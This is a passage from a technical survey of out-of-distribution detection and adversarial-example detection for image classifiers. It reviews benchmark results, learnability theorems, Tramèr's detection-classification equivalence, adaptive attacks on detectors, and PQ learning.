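A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, so a system can use one to reject inputs with a low likelihood p(x). This method is unreliable because such models can give foreign data a higher likelihood than their own training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) review earlier reports of this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* and add a recent case. They scored images with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, using its loss as a stand-in for likelihood. It detected wildlife photographs from iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on close-ups of textures. The model could often reconstruct a texture from a noisy copy although it had never trained on such images. Generative models tend to learn local relations between pixels that many foreign images share.

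Even with a perfect estimate of p(x), a likelihood threshold could reject inputs that are not OOD. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so the threshold would reject dogs long before cats, even though both are in the training distribution.

In many dimensions, an input can also have high density without resembling typical samples. If an input has 10,000 independent coordinates, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, nearly every sample lies about 100 units from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, but samples almost never land near it. A detector that tests whether the distance from the origin is typical would reject the origin, while one that tests the average coordinate would accept it, so the designer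 has to choose which property to test.

Even an accurate model of the training data cannot by itself give the probability that an input is OOD. That probability depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID), where ID means in-distribution, and the model supplies only the denominator. Suppose legitimate inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD inputs one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. An accurate model of the legitimate data gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, but the OOD density is 7.4 times the legitimate density at 2 and about 1/400 of the legitimate density at −2. Li and colleagues show that a model centred far to the left would be a better detector here, although it fits the legitimate data very poorly, but nobody could know this without knowing where the OOD inputs lie.

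### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel's method checks for support at every layer of a network, not only the last. It needs a trained network, its training data and a calibration set of labelled examples that the network has not trained on. For a new input x, the procedure is:

1. Run x through the network and record the output of each layer.
2. At each layer λ, find the k training examples whose outputs are closest to that of x, and collect their labels in a list Ω_λ.
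3. For each possible label j, count the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. This count is the nonconformity, α(x, j) = Σ_λ |{i ∈ Ω_λ : i ≠ j}|.
4. Compare it with the set A of nonconformity values that the calibration examples have for their own true labels, and compute the share that are at least as large: p_j(x) = |{α ∈ A : α ≥ α(x, j)}| / |A|.
5. Predict the label with the largest p_j(x).

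The number p_j(x) is a conformal p-value. It is small when the neighbours of x support label j less than the neighbours of nearly every calibration example support that example's true label. Papernot and McDaniel call the largest p-value the prediction's credibility and define its confidence as one minus the second largest.

Suppose a network for cats and dogs has four layers and receives a photograph of a bus (the counts here are invented). With k = 75, the method finds 300 neighbours across the layers, of which 180 are cats and 120 are dogs. The nonconformity is therefore 120 for "cat" and 180 for "dog". If 30 of 750 calibration examples score at least 120 and six score at least 180, the p-values are 0.04 and 0.008. The method predicts "cat" with 99.2% confidence and 4% credibility. The confidence is high because "dog" fits even worse, while the credibility is low because the training data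 hardly supports "cat".

Rejecting inputs with low credibility limits false rejections. If a legitimate input comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, its nonconformity score for the true label is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. A system that rejects inputs with a credibility below 0.05 will therefore reject at most about 5% of legitimate inputs. This gives no guarantee about the share of OOD inputs the system will catch.

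Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on a network for handwritten digits. Mean credibility on pictures of letters was 6%, compared with a mean softmax confidence of 33%. For a network trained on house numbers and shown CIFAR-10 photographs, the figures were 15% and 52%. These comparisons somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because credibility is also lower on legitimate inputs. The p-value of the true label is spread from 0 to 1 by design, while softmax confidence on familiar images is nearly always above 0.8. Average scores on OOD inputs alone cannot show how well either measure separates those inputs from legitimate ones.

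The method barely changed accuracy on legitimate inputs, and the neighbours it finds in the training data can help explain a prediction. For example, a well-known network labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football "basketball". The ten nearest training images in that class showed basketball players, often with the ball in the air. After Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the label changed to "racket" and the nearest images showed tennis players, mostly on grass.

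### How well the scores separate familiar from foreign

The usual measure of separation is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a random legitimate input gets a higher familiarity score than a random OOD input, counting ties as half:

AUROC = Pr[s(x_in) > s(x_out)] + ½ Pr[s(x_in) = s(x_out)]

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system uses only one, so researchers also report the false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95. Zhang and colleagues define this as the share of legitimate inputs that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. Many other papers, including those by Liu and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, instead report the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of legitimate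 ones. The two numbers usually differ, so FPR95 results from different papers may not be comparable.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on several classifiers trained for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table gives results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of these classifiers, with the best detector for each dataset and measure.

| OOD images | OOD images accepted when 95% of legitimate ones pass | AUROC |
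| --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O, a varied collection | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| NINCO, checked by hand for ImageNet classes | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD, drawn from a larger version of ImageNet | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show something outside its 1,000 classes. One is a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". These images come from the same source as the legitimate ones, so a detector cannot rely on differences in how people collected them. Even the best combination of classifier and detector accepted 64.4% of them. Choosing the best detector for each dataset also favours the defender, because a real defender has to choose before seeing the attacker's images, and Zhang and colleagues found that no method performs best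 everywhere.

Researchers call OOD inputs that resemble the training data near-OOD and less similar ones far-OOD. Detectors often perform much better on far-OOD inputs. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which compares images with written class names, had an AUROC of 0.967 on textures but 0.842 on NINCO. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports near-OOD results for an older classifier, ResNet-50. Plain softmax confidence scored 0.760, and an ensemble of Mahalanobis detectors scored 0.497, no better than guessing.

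High scores can also come from tuning a detector on the kind of OOD data used to test it. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured this effect by fitting detectors to OOD images under two protocols. In the usual protocol, the fitting and test images are different but come from the same OOD dataset. In the stricter one, the fitting data includes nothing from the test dataset. The table shows the average AUROC of a linear detector fitted to the classifier's features, along with that of a score that needs no OOD data.

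| Training data of the classifier | Fitted, same OOD dataset | Fitted, new OOD dataset | No OOD data used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.808 |

On CIFAR-100, fitting the detector appeared to help a great deal, but it made detection worse on OOD data from a new source because the detector had learned to recognise particular datasets. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not cause this problem, so defenders can still tune a simple score this way.

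Results in *AOE* (2026) suggest a similar effect when the classifier itself trains on outliers. Standard outlier training on CIFAR-100 gave an AUROC of 0.883 on near-OOD images but only 0.814 on far-OOD images, which should be easier to detect. The benchmark takes its training outliers from Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of its two near-OOD test sets. This overlap probably explains the reversal, but an attacker can use inputs from a source that appears in no benchmark.

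### When OOD inputs are rare

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) favours measures such as AUROC because they do not depend on the ratio of legitimate to OOD inputs. This makes experiments easier to compare, but the scores do not show how a detector will perform when OOD inputs are rare.

Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 1,000 are OOD. Its detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. It raises

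0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 999,000 = 950 + 49,950 = 50,900

alarms, of which only 950, or 1.9%, are right. If 100,000 of the million inputs were OOD, the same detector would be right in 68% of its alarms. With 1,000 OOD inputs, half the alarms would be right only if the detector wrongly rejected no more than about one legitimate input in a thousand.

This detector would have an FPR95 of 5% under either definition, which is close to the OpenImage-O result and much better than the Fi-ImageNet-1k result. If the OOD inputs were like those in Fi-ImageNet-1k, a detector that rejected 5% of legitimate inputs would catch 350 of the 1,000 OOD inputs. It would raise 50,300 alarms, of which 0.7% would be correct.

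### Whether the scores measure the right thing

Li and colleagues argue that better scores of the same kind will not solve these problems. Energy and softmax confidence measure how strongly the classifier favours its known labels, and feature distances measure whether an input produces unusual features. A defender cannot determine from either whether the input came from a different distribution. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes, and these may not separate those classes from other inputs.

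In one experiment, a network trained on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with about 95% accuracy, but using the Mahalanobis distance to detect images of dogs gave an AUROC of only 0.537. The network had not learned what distinguishes cats from dogs, because it did not need this to tell cats from airplanes or trucks, so the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. Confidence failed in a similar experiment, where a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs "truck" about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

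A fail-safe system arguably only needs to know whether its answer will be right, not where the input came from. Even by that standard, both kinds of score fail on the dogs, because "cat" is wrong and neither score warns of it. The scores are easier to defend by that standard on another of Li and colleagues' examples, ImageNet photographs that contain several of its classes. Models are understandably unsure how to label these, and uncertainty scores barely separated them from ImageNet-OOD images, with an AUROC of about 0.6. OOD detection counts rejecting such a photograph as a mistake, but a cautious system might reasonably reject it.

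To find out how much of the error any feature-based score could avoid, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled features of both ImageNet and a particular OOD dataset, and tested it on held-out images from both. A real detector never has labelled examples from the OOD dataset. No score computed from the features can separate an OOD image from a legitimate one with the same features, so they treat the oracle's remaining error, 1 − AUROC, as irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was still over 5% for the largest network they tested, which had been trained on internet-scale data.

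"Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate images that a linear one cannot, but the difference is probably small. In Lee and Kang's ImageNet experiments, under the usual protocol, a nonlinear detector scored 0.991 and the linear one 0.989.

Real detectors did worse than the oracle, largely because they had no way to identify which features were useful for detection. When Li and colleagues used OOD examples to choose the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average, but directions chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. Rozumnyi and colleagues found a similar gap with a model that compares images to written labels. It accepted 51.3% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images when a language model supplied likely names of classes outside ImageNet. It could recognise most of the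 foreign objects when the researchers supplied the correct names, and accepted only 6.0% of the images.

The common remedies help only in part:

- Adding an "anything else" class works when the training outliers resemble the later ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It detected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
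- Training for low confidence on outliers improved the detection of most new classes, but it reduced accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. A defender may want the model to answer such inputs correctly instead of rejecting them.
- Measuring uncertainty about the model's parameters, for example with an ensemble, becomes less useful as training data grows. The uncertainty shrinks towards zero, although OOD inputs still exist.
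- Training on more varied data generally helps, because a model that has seen many classes learns more of the features that distinguish them. Progress on near-OOD images is slow.

### When OOD detection can be learned

Li and colleagues criticise particular methods, but there are also limits on what any method can learn from legitimate examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, measure a detector's performance by the combined risk

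R_α = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out

where R_in is its error on legitimate inputs, R_out is its error on OOD inputs, and α is the weight on the latter. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm, given n legitimate examples, comes within ε(n) of the lowest risk that its set of possible rules allows, on average over samples, with ε(n) shrinking to zero as n grows. The same ε(n) has to work for every pair of legitimate and OOD distributions under consideration. They give a parallel definition for AUROC.

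"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" (Fang et al., 2022) proves that no algorithm can reliably learn to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from legitimate examples alone if the two distributions may overlap in any way. Where they overlap, the best decision depends on how common OOD inputs are at that point, and legitimate examples contain no information about this. Learning can fail even without overlap, because any finite sample leaves gaps that may contain either unseen legitimate inputs or OOD inputs. For standard fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

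Digital images technically meet that condition, but this helps little in practice because there are so many possible images. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ images. Fang and colleagues also prove positive results for more restricted cases, including images whose subjects and styles differ clearly from the training data. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

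Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that part of this pessimism comes from the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires one sample size, fixed in advance, that is large enough for every distribution under consideration. They also study non-uniform learnability, in which the algorithm keeps drawing examples until it has enough, so the number can depend on the distribution. The algorithm must still stop eventually and meet the required accuracy with high probability.

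| Assumption about the inputs | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate and OOD inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if legitimate inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one group is smooth | Yes | Yes, with the same size limit |
| They do not overlap, and legitimate inputs fill a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
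| The same, and the legitimate distribution has a density | Yes | No, even with the size limit |

The first row strengthens Fang and colleagues' negative result, which still holds when the sample size is allowed to vary. Other rows become positive under the weaker definition, although these results depend heavily on the assumptions.

Garov and Chaudhuri's basic algorithm closely resembles a fail-safe default. It accepts an input only if the input is not OOD under any pair of distributions that could have produced the training sample. When the two groups are more than τ apart, the algorithm is a nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1 that accepts any input within τ of a training example and rejects all others. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false rejections become rarer as the training examples cover more of the legitimate region.

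Filling that region can take an enormous number of examples. A square with sides of 10τ contains 100 cells of width τ, but a ten-dimensional cube with the same sides contains ten billion, and neural network features often have hundreds of dimensions. The defender also has to know τ. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks happen to have favourable properties such as this separation. If an OOD input lies within τ of a training example, the rule accepts it, and collecting more data will not correct the mistake.

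## How well rejection holds up against attackers who know the rule

Papernot expected attackers to adapt to whatever threshold a system uses. An adaptive attacker knows the rejection rule and adjusts an input until the system accepts it and gets it wrong. Most published detection scores come from inputs that nobody altered to get past the detector, so they are weak evidence of how well rejection works against such attackers.

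Much of the research concerns adversarial examples, natural inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. For images, the limit on the change usually applies to each colour value. These values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 means no value may change by more than 8. A detector is meant to recognise and reject the altered images.

### What an adaptive test measures

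Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish attackers by what they know about the detector. An attacker with no knowledge is unaware of the detector and attacks only the classifier. One with limited knowledge has the detector's design but not its parameters, and so must develop attacks against a substitute. One with full knowledge has both. If a detector misses attacks by someone unaware of it, better-informed attackers can use the same attacks. A detector that withstands attackers with full knowledge also withstands those with limited knowledge.

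Catching an attacker who doesn't know about the detector shows only that current attacks leave traces, which the attacker had no reason to avoid. Testing against an attacker who knows exactly how the detector works measures whether the attacker can fool the model without leaving those traces. A successful attack proves that an attacker can bypass the detector, but a failed one may only mean that the tester's attack was weak. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious way to adapt an attack to a detector often made the detector look much stronger than it was.

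"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" describes tests of ten then-recent detectors from seven papers, all of which were bypassed. Six did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker took it into account, every attack succeeded, and the changes to the images were only about 10% larger on average.

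*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar collapse. Its score measures how consistent a classifier's decision stays when the defender perturbs the image. At 8/255, the score had an AUROC of 0.73 against attacks that ignored it and 0.05 against an attack that also aimed for consistency. Under the latter attack, an attacked image almost always scored as more consistent than a clean one.

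However, the more weight that attack put on consistency, the less often it fooled the classifier. An altered image that passes the detector and still gets the right label does no harm. An adaptive test should therefore report how often the attack both passes the detector and causes an error, which AUROC alone does not measure.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Breaking one detector does not show whether the next will withstand attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that any robust detector could be used to build a robust classifier.

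A detector here is a classifier that can also output ⊥, meaning "no answer". It is robust at distance ε on a natural input x with true label y if it labels x correctly and gives every input within ε of x either the label y or ⊥. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. A classifier that cannot reject is robust on x only if it gives every input within ε of x the label y. In both cases, robust accuracy is the share of natural inputs on which the system is robust.

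The theorem says that a detector with a given robust accuracy at distance ε yields a classifier with at least the same robust accuracy at distance ε/2. When the classifier receives an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, it does the following:

1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, the classifier outputs that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts. It outputs the detector's label for that input, x′.
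3. If the detector rejects all of them, the classifier guesses.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε, and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. If the detector gives x̂ a label, that label is y, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different input x′ first, but x′ cannot be far from x:

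d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Within ε of x, the detector outputs only y or ⊥. It did not output ⊥ for x′, so it must have output y. The classifier is therefore right on every input where the detector is robust.

The same argument applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips never turn one valid message into the other. It can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message. A natural image corresponds to the valid message, and the attacker's changes correspond to the errors.

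Tramèr also proved the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a defender can build a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2 of it. If an attacker moves an input x by up to ε, the point halfway between x and the altered input is within ε/2 of both. The classifier is robust at ε/2, so it gives this halfway point the correct label for x. If it gives the altered input any other label, the detector rejects that input. The detector also rejects unaltered inputs that lie too close to a class boundary, so its accuracy on clean data falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

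The theorem lets researchers compare claims that look unrelated. Tramèr imagines two claimed defences for CIFAR-10. The first is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the second can reject inputs and has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. Researchers would immediately doubt the first claim, because the best known classifier trained without external data reached only about 79% at 4/255. By the theorem, the second claim implies the first, even though it sounds more modest because rejecting seems easier than classifying.

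### Checking published detectors

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he used a cautious estimate:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false rejection rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on clean inputs)

One CIFAR-10 detector wrongly rejected up to 20% of clean images, missed up to 19% of attacks and misclassified 5% of clean images, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The attacks could change each image by a straight-line distance of up to 4. The results therefore imply a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at distance 2, where the best known classifier reached 10%. The same paper's experiment on handwritten digits allowed changes larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom can turn one digit into another, so no detector could have done well.

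For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published results implied a classifier better than any known at the time. One of these was the original Mahalanobis detector, whose results implied 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, compared with 59% for the best known classifier. None of the 14 papers claimed such a breakthrough. Most had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered all attacks.

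The test cannot prove that a detector is broken, since its designers might have made a breakthrough without noticing. It also cannot show that a detector works, because a modest claim can still be wrong. Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. In Tramèr's comparison, a certified detector has 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, and a certified classifier has 39% at 4/255. At twice those distances, the figures are 32% and 33%.

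Robust classification has improved slowly, so the test remains demanding. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) put the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 71% for changes of up to 8/255. The figure comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a standard set of attacks and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. *Auto-ART* (April 2026) still used a model with 70.69% robust accuracy as its state-of-the-art example. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) compares robust models with robust accuracy between 27% and 64% and clean accuracy between 82% and 94%.

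The 2024 paper also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. In its small study, people scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one image in ten had changed so much that its original label no longer fit. A claim that a detector has 95% robust accuracy at 16/255 would therefore imply that a classifier at 8/255 can match the original labels more often than people do.

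### Where the equivalence stops

The classifier in Tramèr's proof needs too much computation to run. If each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values can change by up to 4/255, each has up to nine possible settings, so the classifier must search up to 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images. The theorem therefore does not rule out a practical detector for a task that has no practical robust classifier.

Tramèr argues that claims implying even an impractical classifier of this kind deserve suspicion, because a lack of computation does not seem to be what limits robustness. On CIFAR-10, training on attacked images already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training set. The difficulty is extending this to new images, which seems to require more data. The proof adds only computation at inference time, not data, and nobody knew how to use such computation to make classifiers much more robust.

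For artificial tasks, limits on computation can matter a great deal. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) constructs tasks where a robust classifier exists and a few examples contain enough information to find it, but finding it is computationally intractable for a broad class of algorithms. Tramèr notes that his theorem doesn't make detection hard for such tasks. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes a classifier that is robust only against attackers with limited computing power. Harmful inputs exist, but such attackers are much less likely to find them. Under Tramèr's definition, those inputs are still failures.

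Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compared detecting hostile inputs with answering them correctly when attackers and defenders have limited computational resources. They proved that for classification, a defence that detects hostile inputs exists if and only if one that answers them correctly does. They also showed that, if certain cryptographic tools exist, detection is harder for a generative task in which each input has many correct outputs. In that task, the defender can answer hostile inputs correctly but cannot detect them.

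An October 2026 revision of the paper, now titled *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* and written with Anastasiia Struss, explains why classification differs from generative tasks. A defender can compare two models and flag any input on which they disagree. In classification, a disagreement means that at least one model is wrong, because only one label is correct, whereas two different outputs in a generative task may both be valid.

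Gluch and colleagues build their generative task from a long computation that nobody can shorten. Each question is a point along the computation, and a correct answer is a point further on. The attacker feeds the model's answers back as new questions until the model fails, using encryption to hide how far along each question is. The defender cannot flag the hard questions because it cannot tell them from easy ones, but it can answer them correctly by continuing the computation on the encrypted question.

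This result weakens Tramèr's assumption that extra computation at inference time does not help, but only for a task designed to show that it can. For image classifiers, Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation of defences that do extra computation on each input. Under adaptive attack, none of them did better than defences without the extra computation.

Cryptography can also defeat detection in classification. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) proves that some tasks allow attacks that no efficient defender can distinguish from natural data. In a simple example from the paper, each natural input contains its label in plain text beside an encrypted copy. An attacker encrypts one label and writes a random label beside it in plain text. The encrypted label is the true one, but a defender without the key cannot check whether the two match.

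Tramèr's theorem also covers only bounded changes, since its proof requires a measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. It does not cover adversarial patches, such as stickers on a stop sign, because researchers measure a patch by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, and two small patches in opposite corners do not combine into one small patch. Inputs that do not start from a natural example are outside the theorem too.

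### OOD detectors under attack

An attacker can perturb an OOD input so that it looks familiar and passes the check. They can also perturb a legitimate input so that it looks foreign and is rejected, which could put a service out of use. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, tested both attacks on detectors for CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC under the first attack, averaged over the benchmark's OOD datasets.

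| Familiarity score | Changes up to 2/255 | Up to 4/255 | Up to 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.038 |
| Energy | 0.552 | 0.229 | 0.032 |
| Distance to the class boundary | 0.695 | 0.435 | 0.179 |
| Confidence, smoothed | 0.777 | 0.700 | 0.527 |
| Energy, smoothed | 0.806 | 0.700 | 0.512 |
| Distance to the class boundary, smoothed | 0.810 | 0.746 | 0.588 |

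At a perturbation size of 8/255, an attacked OOD image got higher softmax confidence than a random legitimate image about 96% of the time. Reversing the rule would not help, because the attacker could then submit unaltered OOD images.

The smoothed scores come from a method called ROSS, which adds random noise to each of 25 copies of the input and takes the median of their scores. To move the median, the attacker has to change the scores of about half the copies, whatever the noise is. Scores for OOD inputs tend to vary more between copies, so ROSS also measures this variation and raises the final score when it is low, provided the median is already fairly high.

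Smoothing helped against both kinds of attack, but some older methods help mainly against one. PRO, for example, perturbs each input to lower its score, because the scores of OOD inputs usually fall further. At 4/255, one version of PRO had an AUROC of 0.72 when the attacker made legitimate images look OOD, but only 0.41 when the attacker made OOD images look legitimate.

The smoothed scores at 8/255 are still close to chance, and for a network trained on CIFAR-100 they were worse than chance, between 0.38 and 0.45. More noise gives more protection but makes the detector worse on unaltered inputs. These measurements don't guarantee robustness, and in the main comparison the attack targeted the original score rather than the smoothed one. The consistency results also suggest a possible weakness. An attack there made altered images more stable than clean ones, and an attacker who did the same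 to ROSS might receive the bonus it gives to stable inputs.

Training a detector on attacks aimed at it can help more than testing for stability. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to recover the correct label from attacked images. The system rejects an input if the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's answer. On CIFAR-10, 57% of successful attacks at 8/255 got past the verifier, compared with 99% to 100% for attacks aimed at softmax confidence, energy and a simplified Mahalanobis distance. When the verifier was trained without the adaptive attacks, 99.8% got past it.

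These results are modest enough to be plausible under Tramèr's test. The system wrongly rejected 5.6% of clean images, and the classifier misclassified 7.0%, so its robust accuracy with rejection is roughly

1 − (0.056 + 0.572 + 0.070) ≈ 0.30

The best classifiers on RobustBench correctly classify about 71% of attacked images at the same distance without rejecting anything. The verifier's main advantage is that it keeps a classifier with 93% clean accuracy. But it protects much less against kinds of changes it did not train on. When the attack was limited by the total change to an image instead of the change to each value, 96% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 got past the verifier.

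### Detectors that depend on a secret

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, report much higher detection rates. They convert each colour value to a whole number and round it to the next prime up or down, with a secret list of bits setting the direction. With two decimal places, for example, 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41. The detector compares the image's neighbours in this rounded form with its neighbours in the network's features, on the theory that an attack disturbs the two differently. It distinguished clean from attacked images with over 95% accuracy for 12 of 13 kinds of attack, and with 85.7% accuracy for the other, blurring.

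To apply Tramèr's test, suppose that half the test images were clean, that the attacks went up to 8/255, and that the classifier misclassifies 5% of clean images. An accuracy of 97.9%, the result for a strong standard attack, then means that the two detection error rates add up to 4.2%. Robust accuracy with rejection would be at least 91%, which implies that a classifier exists with 91% robust accuracy at 4/255. That is higher than the figure in Tramèr's hypothetical example of a doubtful claim. The result may well be correct for the attacks tested, but it is poor evidence about other attacks.

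Kaul and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knew the detector's design but not its secret bits, and detection fell to between 84% and 90%. Tramèr's theorem covers every harmful input within the distance limit, including those an attacker could find only by knowing the secret, so it does not rule out a detector that is safe only while the bits stay secret. Kaul and colleagues' mathematical guarantees don't settle whether their detector is safe either, because they rest on assumptions about how the network responds to small changes.

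A system can rely on a secret and still be well designed. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, open design, permits a system to depend on a key that its owner can protect and replace, but not on attackers' ignorance of how it works. The secret bits are such a key, but it is less clear how much protection they give. At four decimal places, a resolution the paper discusses, the two possible roundings of a value differ by less than 1/255, so an attacker who guesses every bit wrong is still off by less than one brightness level per value. Testing against an attacker who knows the bits would show how much the defense depends on them.

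Hiding whether a model has any defence can also help. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks across 181 models. Each attack altered images using a substitute model, then transferred them to the target. Attackers did best when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, using a defended substitute against an undefended target reduced the damage to accuracy by at least 49 percentage points on average. Using an undefended substitute against a defended target reduced the damage much less, by about 5 points in the comparison with the weakest defended substitute. Secrecy therefore gave the most protection to models that had no defence. The defended models came from RobustBench, which mainly collects robust classifiers, so the figures may differ for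 detectors.

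## What rejection can guarantee when test inputs are arbitrary

Tramèr's theorem covers small changes to natural inputs, and Geifman and El-Yaniv's threshold guarantee covers inputs from the training distribution. Attackers don't have to stay within either limit. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved a guarantee that holds for any test inputs, provided the system can reject inputs and has access to the unlabeled test inputs before it decides which ones to reject. Nobody had previously proved such a guarantee, even for very simple classification rules.

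### What PQ learning asks for

The framework is called PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q, which can differ in any way. A fixed rule f gives every input its correct label, 0 or 1. The learner does not know f but knows a class C of possible rules that contains it. It receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled ones from Q, and it produces a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it will answer. Two quantities measure how well it does:

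err_Q = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x) and x ∈ S], for x drawn from Q

rej_P = Pr[x ∉ S], for x drawn from P

A PQ learner must keep err_Q + rej_P below any chosen ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every P, every Q and every f in C. The number of examples it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

The error here, err_Q, is the probability that the system accepts a test input and gets it wrong, whereas selective risk is the error rate among accepted inputs only. If a system answers 100 of 1,000 test inputs and gets 50 of those wrong, err_Q is 5% but the selective risk is 50%. When a system rejects most of Q, err_Q can therefore be low even if many of the system's answers are wrong.

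It may seem strange to limit rejections on P when the system will be working on Q. But no learner can promise to reject few inputs from an arbitrary Q. If every training example is a photograph of an animal and every test input is an X-ray, the training labels say nothing about the right answers, and the only safe course is to reject everything. What a learner can promise depends on how far apart the distributions are:

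rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. If it is 0.3 and the system rejects 1% of P, the system rejects at most 31% of Q. If P and Q don't overlap, the distance is 1, so the bound is at least 100% and therefore uninformative. A second bound, which is often more useful, covers only inputs that are at most Λ times as common under Q as under P. Rejected inputs of this kind make up at most Λ · rej_P of all of Q, which is 5% when Λ = 5 and rej_P = 1%.

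### Why the learner has to see the test inputs

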